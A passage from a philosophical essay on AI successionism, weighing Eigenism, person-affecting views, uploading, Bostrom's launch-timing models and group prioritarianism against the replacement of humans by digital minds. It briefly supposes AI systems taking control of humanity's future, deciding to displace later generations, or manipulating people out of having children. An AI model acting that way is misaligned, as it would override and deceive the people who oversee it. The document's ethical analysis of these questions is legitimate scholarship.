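AI Frontiers mainly criticizes utilitarians. It counts Sutton among the accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use, but argues that utilitarians are more dangerous because their compassion makes them persuasive. It cites estimates by UC Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. AI Frontiers also concedes that perhaps none of the influential people it names would endorse extinction.

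Impartiality between species does not by itself lead to replacement, contrary to the philosophical charge against it. The charge is that impartial people would have to give everything to "super-beneficiaries", AIs that gained more well-being than humans from the same resources. But someone who cared equally about every existing being, whatever its species, could give no weight to possible people and so have no reason to create super-beneficiaries. Replacement follows when a theory also counts possible people and adds up everyone's well-being. The charge is stronger once super-beneficiaries exist, because equal concern could then direct most resources to them.

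AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism instead. In *Eigenism*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks proposes that an agent *u* should judge an outcome by

S_u = Σ c_u(i) · w(i)

where *w(i)* is the well-being of individual *i* and *c_u(i)* is how closely *i* is connected to *u*. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between. He treats identity as a pattern of information, including memories, relationships and projects, and measures connection by how much of the pattern someone carries. If several individuals carry the same piece, they split the credit for it.

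We can illustrate this with the three futures from earlier. Suppose the existing community's pattern has ten equally large pieces, and everyone within each group of successors carries the same pieces. We compare the successors after the existing people have died.

| Successors | Pieces carried | Well-being of each | Connected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 humans (H) | 6 | 60 | 36 |
| 10 digital minds (D) | 1 | 90 | 9 |
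| 100 digital minds (D+) | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| 10 digital minds raised among humans | 6 | 90 | 54 |

Under Eigenism, a hundred disconnected digital minds count for no more than ten, because the larger group only splits the same credit into smaller shares. Human successors count for more than either group. Eigenism therefore avoids the conclusion that enough new minds can always outweigh humanity.

The last row is a problem for AI Frontiers' claim that Eigenism does not recommend replacing humans. With these numbers, digital minds score higher once they carry more than four pieces. Eigenism gives people a reason to resist replacement by strangers, but much less reason to resist minds that share their history and continue their projects. Hendrycks wants AIs to form such ties with particular people, so that protecting those people becomes part of an AI's own interest. Keeping the people alive preserves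 memories and relationships that exist nowhere else, but a large enough gain in well-being could outweigh losing them.

Much then depends on what counts as a piece. Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from an AI company told Samuel that humans need not survive because the human spirit will live on in AIs, which learn from human text. Hendrycks gives more importance to private memories and shared experience, which training text mostly leaves out.

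Splitting the credit also gives a human whose memories and habits are much like their neighbours' less weight than an eccentric, although it would be just as bad for either of them to suffer.

### Partiality and speciesism

According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The term, coined by analogy with racism, means giving someone's interests less weight merely because of their species. If Page was right, partiality towards humans is a prejudice, and Eigenism only expresses that prejudice as a formula.

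*Eigenism* calls partiality a "recognition of identity rather than a bias". Its example is a parent who saves their own child, rather than two strangers, from a burning building. It also describes a mayor of Chicago who sells the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a blissful AI. The sale might raise total well-being, but the mayor would have betrayed the city.

Unlike a bigot, the parent does not think their child is worth more than other children, and they accept that other parents may favour their own. Their love also does not entitle them to harm strangers. People who favour humans in the same way must accept that digital minds may favour their own kind too. This answers the charge of prejudice, but it leaves no impartial way to settle a conflict between the two groups, which the digital minds would win if Sutton's fourth step is right.

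People can also use connection to justify prejudice. Many feel closer to their own ethnic group, and Eigenism would let them give everyone else less weight for that reason. Hendrycks says that strangers' weight never falls to zero, but a low weight could still excuse a lot of neglect.

Page's charge is weakest when no digital minds exist yet, because declining to create them leaves no digital mind with a complaint and shows contempt for nobody. The second reason is needed because a government that arranged for only one race to be born would be racist even though no unborn child could complain. It would be showing contempt for living people of other races. Once digital minds exist and can suffer, discounting their pain because they run on silicon would be prejudice. Sutton's 2023 warning that it would be wrong to treat powerful AIs as slaves is more convincing in that case.

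### Why people find succession attractive

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for why successionism spreads. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but also want to think of themselves as good. An ideology that presents human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable resolves this conflict, so it can spread whether or not it is true. The idea that AIs are our children can spread for the same reason, because it makes losing control feel like ordinary parenthood.

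This may explain some people's enthusiasm, but it does not refute their arguments. One commenter objected that the essay gave psychological explanations for its opponents' views before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about belief in AI safety. Its appendix does include a few direct arguments. The best is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some future succession might be good, then act as if they had shown that the likely one would be good. Sutton is open to this criticism because his four steps don't specify which kind of successor will arrive.

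### Handing over control

In November 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether humans should give up control to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) distinguishes people who welcome human extinction from supporters of "handover", under which humans survive but AI directs their future. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it.

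On 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported a clash among AI leaders over whether humans should willingly step aside, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted this (Amanda Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) reports that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang agreed that humans should keep authority over society's future. They differed on whether humans could surrender that authority or become unable to exercise it. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's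 own writing, and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, suggest support for handover.

Sutton's four steps, if they succeed, support only a handover of decision-making to AI, not the replacement of humanity. Either could happen without the other. Humans might go on having children for thousands of years under an AI's rule, or they might stay in charge until the last of them died, as Shiller's proposal allows.

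The non-identity problem also matters less for handover, at least at first, because existing people would lose their say over the future and could object on their own behalf. Later generations might owe their existence to the world the AI had arranged, which would make their complaint harder to state. They would also have no way to stop the AI if it decided that their resources could support better lives than theirs.

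## Who is harmed by replacement, and what person-affecting views leave unsaid

Replacement most clearly harms people when it kills them. In the three futures compared earlier, the ten existing people had 70 units each. Suppose instead that someone kills them early in D+, to free land and power for the digital minds, so that each has only 30. Their combined loss of 400 units lowers the total for D+ from 9,700 to 9,300, while the total for H is 1,300. On the total view, D+ would have been better without the killing, but even with it D+ is about seven times as good as H.

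With ten digital successors instead of a hundred, the total would fall from 1,600 to 1,200, and H would have the higher total. So whether the killing is acceptable on the total view depends on the number of successors, which is easy to increase when they are software.

### Dying out and being gone

Philosophers who write about extinction distinguish going extinct, a process that existing people live through, from being extinct, the state that follows it. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process. Extinction that involves suffering or early death is therefore bad, but extinction that happens because everyone freely stops having children may not be bad at all. On further-loss views, the state is bad too, because it prevents future happiness or art, or leaves human projects unfinished.

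Replacement can bring some of these further losses without the others. If digital minds fare better than humans would have, someone who regrets extinction only for the lost well-being has nothing to regret, but someone who would miss human singing and family jokes still does. On an equivalence view, the early deaths of the ten are equally bad whether a hundred blissful minds replace them or the planet is left empty.

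Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, points out that several writers on extinction risk use "humanity" to cover more than *Homo sapiens*. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. In that sense, digital minds could kill every human alive without humanity going extinct. Two people who both want to prevent "human extinction" might therefore want opposite outcomes.

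Objections from rights and consent need no comparison of totals. The ten have a right not to be killed, and the happiness of a hundred new minds doesn't cancel it. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives one account of why. On this theory an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and existing people could reasonably reject a principle that let others kill them to make room. If the digital minds are never created, there is nobody on the other side to reject anything. (Some philosophers dispute this last step and think contractualism could allow possible people a claim to exist.)

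These objections don't apply if all ten people freely decide to have no children, because that decision violates nobody's rights. If an AI talked them out of parenthood, their consent would count only if the AI used good arguments rather than manipulation. Nine people can't consent on behalf of the tenth, but the tenth has a right only to live and perhaps to have a child, and no right that the others have children too. Rights protect people from being killed or coerced, but humanity could still end without either.

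### Whether an upload survives

Suppose the ten upload their minds when each has had 30 units of well-being. The scan destroys the body, and each upload then enjoys another 500 units. If the upload is the same person, that person ends up with 530 units instead of 70. If it is someone new, the original person loses 40 units and a stranger gains 500. The total is 5,300 either way, so on the total view it doesn't matter whether the upload is the same person. On a person-affecting view it does matter, because uploading either benefits the ten enormously or kills them.

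Sauchelli describes two leading theories of what we are. Animalism holds that each of us is a living human organism, so nobody survives as software. The psychological approach holds that each of us is something like a mind, which lasts as long as enough memories, plans and character traits carry over. On this view a person might survive uploading, unless such mental states depend on a biological brain. If functionalism is true, mental states are defined by the role they play and not the material they run on, so a person could survive as an upload.

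A slower change causes trouble for animalists. Sauchelli imagines that the environment decays and people replace their bodies bit by bit, until only the upper parts of their brains are biological. An animalist has to say that these people have died, even if they remember their childhoods and still love their families. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, and thinks the psychological approach suits them better. He seems right about what they believe, but their belief is weak evidence that anyone would survive.

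Some versions of the psychological approach even allow a newly built AI to be "one of us". Sauchelli is not convinced that digital systems can have the right sort of consciousness, and so doubts that present kinds of AI qualify. Even if they did, this would matter less to existing people than it sounds, because a new AI would be one of us in the way that a newborn baby is, and would not be any of the ten people who died.

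Copying makes the question harder. If someone's upload runs on two machines, both copies have an equal claim to be the original. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* uses cases like this, in which one person splits into several, to argue that person-affecting views either face versions of the problems that impersonal views face or are less person-affecting than they seem. If every copy of an upload counts as a continuation of the original, making a thousand happy copies looks like a way of benefiting an existing person, so a person-affecting view might again give us reason to fill the world with happy minds.

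The distinction between surviving and being replaced also divides people in Silicon Valley. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the current focus on successionism leaves out a larger group, who want to become the posthumans that take over, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Successionists would instead build new, autonomous AIs that displace humans like an invasive species on an island. Torres places OpenAI's Sam Altman in the larger group, noting that he signed up with a company that offers to preserve his brain for uploading.

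Torres regards both camps as favouring extinction. Some people hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, that posthumans should exist alongside ordinary humans. Torres finds this implausible because posthumans would have no use for humans, who would take up land and energy. This assumes posthumans would keep only what was useful to them, but many people support elderly relatives who are of no use to them, and some posthumans would have human relatives.

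Replacement by uploaded humans still differs morally from replacement by new AIs. If people survive being uploaded, those who choose to become posthuman may gain a great deal, and the species could disappear without any existing person dying. The people with a complaint would then be those who refused and were pushed aside. Existing people would have no such way to survive replacement by new AIs.

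### The cost of refusing to compare

If replacement kills nobody, an objection to it needs grounds other than the wrongness of killing. A strong person-affecting view rules out Beneficent Replacement, the principle that swapping a happy human for ten super-beneficiaries makes a population better. Nobody is better off after the swap, because the ten did not exist before it. Hong assumes that a person cannot be better off, worse off or equally well off in a world where they never exist.

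It is tempting to conclude that the two populations are equally good. Hong shows that they can't be:

1. Start with 100 humans, and compare them with 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries. Hong calls one of the ten "Super Siri".
2. Multiply Super Siri's well-being by a hundred and change nothing else. This is an improvement, since it is better for Super Siri and worse for nobody.
3. If the second population was exactly as good as the 100 humans, the improved version must be better than the 100 humans.
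4. But nobody is better off in the improved version than among the 100 humans, where Super Siri doesn't exist. On a strong view, then, it can't be better.

The solution is to call the populations incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Hong concludes that a strong person-affecting view must treat any two populations with different members as incomparable.

A strong person-affecting view that blocks replacement by treating worlds with different people as incomparable also implies that a murderous replacement does not have a worse outcome. In a footnote, Hong imagines a world where only Alice exists, a world where Alice and Bob both exist, and a world where someone kills Alice to produce Bob. On this view, the killing does not make the third world worse than the first. The same goes for H and the version of D+ in which the ten die early. The murders could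 still violate rights, but the objection to them would rest entirely on those rights.

A defender could instead compare outcomes only by how existing people fare. The killing then makes D+ worse again, and H and the peaceful D+ tie at 700. Super Siri is no longer a problem, because its well-being doesn't count. But its suffering wouldn't count either, so it would make no difference whether engineers set out to build a blissful mind or a tormented one. Depletion would also count as an improvement. In Hong's version, existing people have 110 if they exploit the environment and 100 if they conserve it, so exploiting it would be better on this view, even though the people who come later would have 50 instead of 100.

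A third option, which Hong attributes to Ralf Bader, allows comparisons between populations of the same size. This gives humanity only limited help. D+ would be incomparable with H, but D would be better than H because it has as many people and a higher total.

None of these views gives a reason to have human children rather than digital ones. As Hong observes, someone who is neutral about creating a happy super-beneficiary must also be neutral about creating a happy human. Partiality towards humans might give such a reason, but the case for preserving humanity would then rest on that partiality rather than on these views.

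Weak views avoid the embarrassment about depletion. They allow an outcome to be worse overall although it is worse for no one, and for the same reason they allow replacement to be better overall. Extra weight for existing people can tip the balance towards H when someone kills them in D+, but the weight has to be large. If each unit of theirs counts *w* times, H beats the murderous D+ only when

700w + 600 > 300w + 9,000

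which means that *w* must be more than 21. With a thousand digital minds in place of a hundred, it would have to be about 224. Yet in Hong's depletion case any weight above 5 already favours exploiting the environment. These are toy numbers, but the difficulty is general. A weight heavy enough to protect existing people from being outnumbered also lets them treat later generations badly.

### Why existing people might want AI sooner

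Concern for existing people can also be a reason to speed up the technology that threatens to replace them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die anyway.

His simplest model gives existing people 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

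(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

and so whenever *x* is below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's other models let people wait while researchers make AI safer. In one, which includes discounting and risk aversion, safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The best delay is then about 1.1 years if the initial risk is 20%, and 8.4 years if it is 50%. If the risk is 80% and nothing reduces it, the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means reaching the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

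In a footnote to the simple model, Bostrom remarks that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch would then count as worthwhile under the model even if it were certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, provided the other three got 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise, because the three survivors would have 4,200 years between them, while the hundred would otherwise have had 4,000. Giving less value to extra years helps only somewhat. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the highest acceptable share of deaths would still be about 83%. The model also includes no protection for individuals who don't want to take part.

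When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit made a related complaint. Kulveit thought the surgery analogy left out the patient's own preferences, such as wanting their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch, and that one can work out the trade-offs for a patient without taking the decision away from them. He did not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, but thought it might be one view in a "moral parliament".

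Another commenter argued that existing people care a great deal about the future of humanity. The commenter thought almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Someone else replied that falling birth rates and heavy discounting of the future suggest otherwise. Bostrom thought governments act more as if they were serving current citizens than as if they were neutral between all possible people.

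For replacement, this dispute matters more than the exact dates. If existing people's preferences count, and many of them want human descendants, then replacement is bad for those people, and there is a reason to oppose it even on a strong person-affecting view. This may be the best reason available on such a view, but it would disappear if people came to want digital children instead, or stopped caring.

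Bostrom sets aside digital minds with moral status, so his paper doesn't directly settle anything about successors. But if an AI launch went wrong and killed everyone, then on a view where only existing people matter, it would make no difference whether the AI went on to fill the galaxy with joy or left it empty.

### Counting humanity as a group

Hong's alternative is to give weight to the well-being of groups. He points out that many people would rather save a dwindling population of polar bears than build a shopping mall, even if the mall would produce more well-being for humans. Group prioritarianism explains this by saying that benefits matter more when they go to a worse-off group. For humans and super-beneficiaries, the value of an outcome is

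O = g(w_s) + g(w_h)

where *w_s* and *w_h* are the total well-being of the two groups and *g* is a function that flattens out as well-being rises.

Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much well-being from the same resources. If *y* is their percentage of all resources, *x* is the human percentage and *g* is the square root, the task is to maximise

√(1000y) + √x, with x + y = 100

At the best division, moving a little from one group to the other makes no difference. This happens when digital minds get 1,000 times as much as humans, which leaves humans with about 0.1%. At an efficiency of 10,000 to 1, humans would get about 0.01%, the share that Shulman and Bostrom proposed. With logarithms, the factor of 1,000 becomes a constant that doesn't affect the choice, and the best split is 50–50.

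| Human share | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 230.7 | 14.7 |
| 0.1% | 316.4 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 316.2 | minus infinity |

With a square-root curve, replacing humanity is only about 0.05% worse than the best division, so almost any small practical advantage of having no humans would make replacement the better option. Giving humans half would be far worse than giving them nothing. With a logarithmic curve, replacement is infinitely bad. Hong chose the square root for its simplicity, and the polar bear case doesn't show which curve is right.

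The results also depend on what counts as a group. If each individual is a group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like the total view. Both views favour replacement. Hong suggests that a relevant group is one whose defining features help explain large differences in well-being. Humans and super-beneficiaries would then be separate groups, but people whose surnames begin with K would not be a group. He admits this is only a rule of thumb, and that minorities can be distinct groups even when they are as well off as everyone else.

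That admission could hurt humans, because digital minds might come in a thousand designs, each with its own language and customs. If every design were a group, humans would get about 0.1% even with logarithms. But if uploads count as human, the human group could thrive with no biological members.

Hong also needs a rule to prevent the creation of new groups from counting as an improvement. If a group contributes the square root of its units, a group with 1,000 units contributes 31.6. But if someone slightly oppresses its bald members and so splits it into two groups with about 500 units each, the two together contribute about 44.7. To avoid rewarding oppression, Hong treats populations that contain different groups as incomparable. A drawback is that forming a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either.

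Humanity already exists, so Hong counts it as a group in every future open to us, even one in which it has died out. He can therefore say that a future of super-beneficiaries alone (D+) is worse than one they share with humans. But he cannot say that D+ is worse than a future with only humans (H), because H lacks the super-beneficiaries' group and is incomparable with the other two futures. The strong person-affecting view also made H and D+ incomparable. Hong's theory therefore objects to replacement only when coexistence is also an option.

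If an extinct group still counts, its past well-being may count too. Hong seems committed to this, because he thinks a group that was oppressed in the past can have a claim to reparations even after it has caught up. Let *P* be the well-being that humans have already had, measured in the same units as *x*. The human term becomes √(P + x), and the best human share falls to

x = (100 − 1000P) / 1001

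Once *P* reaches 0.1, humans' share is zero. So if past humans have already had as much well-being as their descendants could get from 0.1% of all future resources, the square-root version implies that humanity should be replaced after all. Under the logarithmic version, humans would still get nearly half of the resources.
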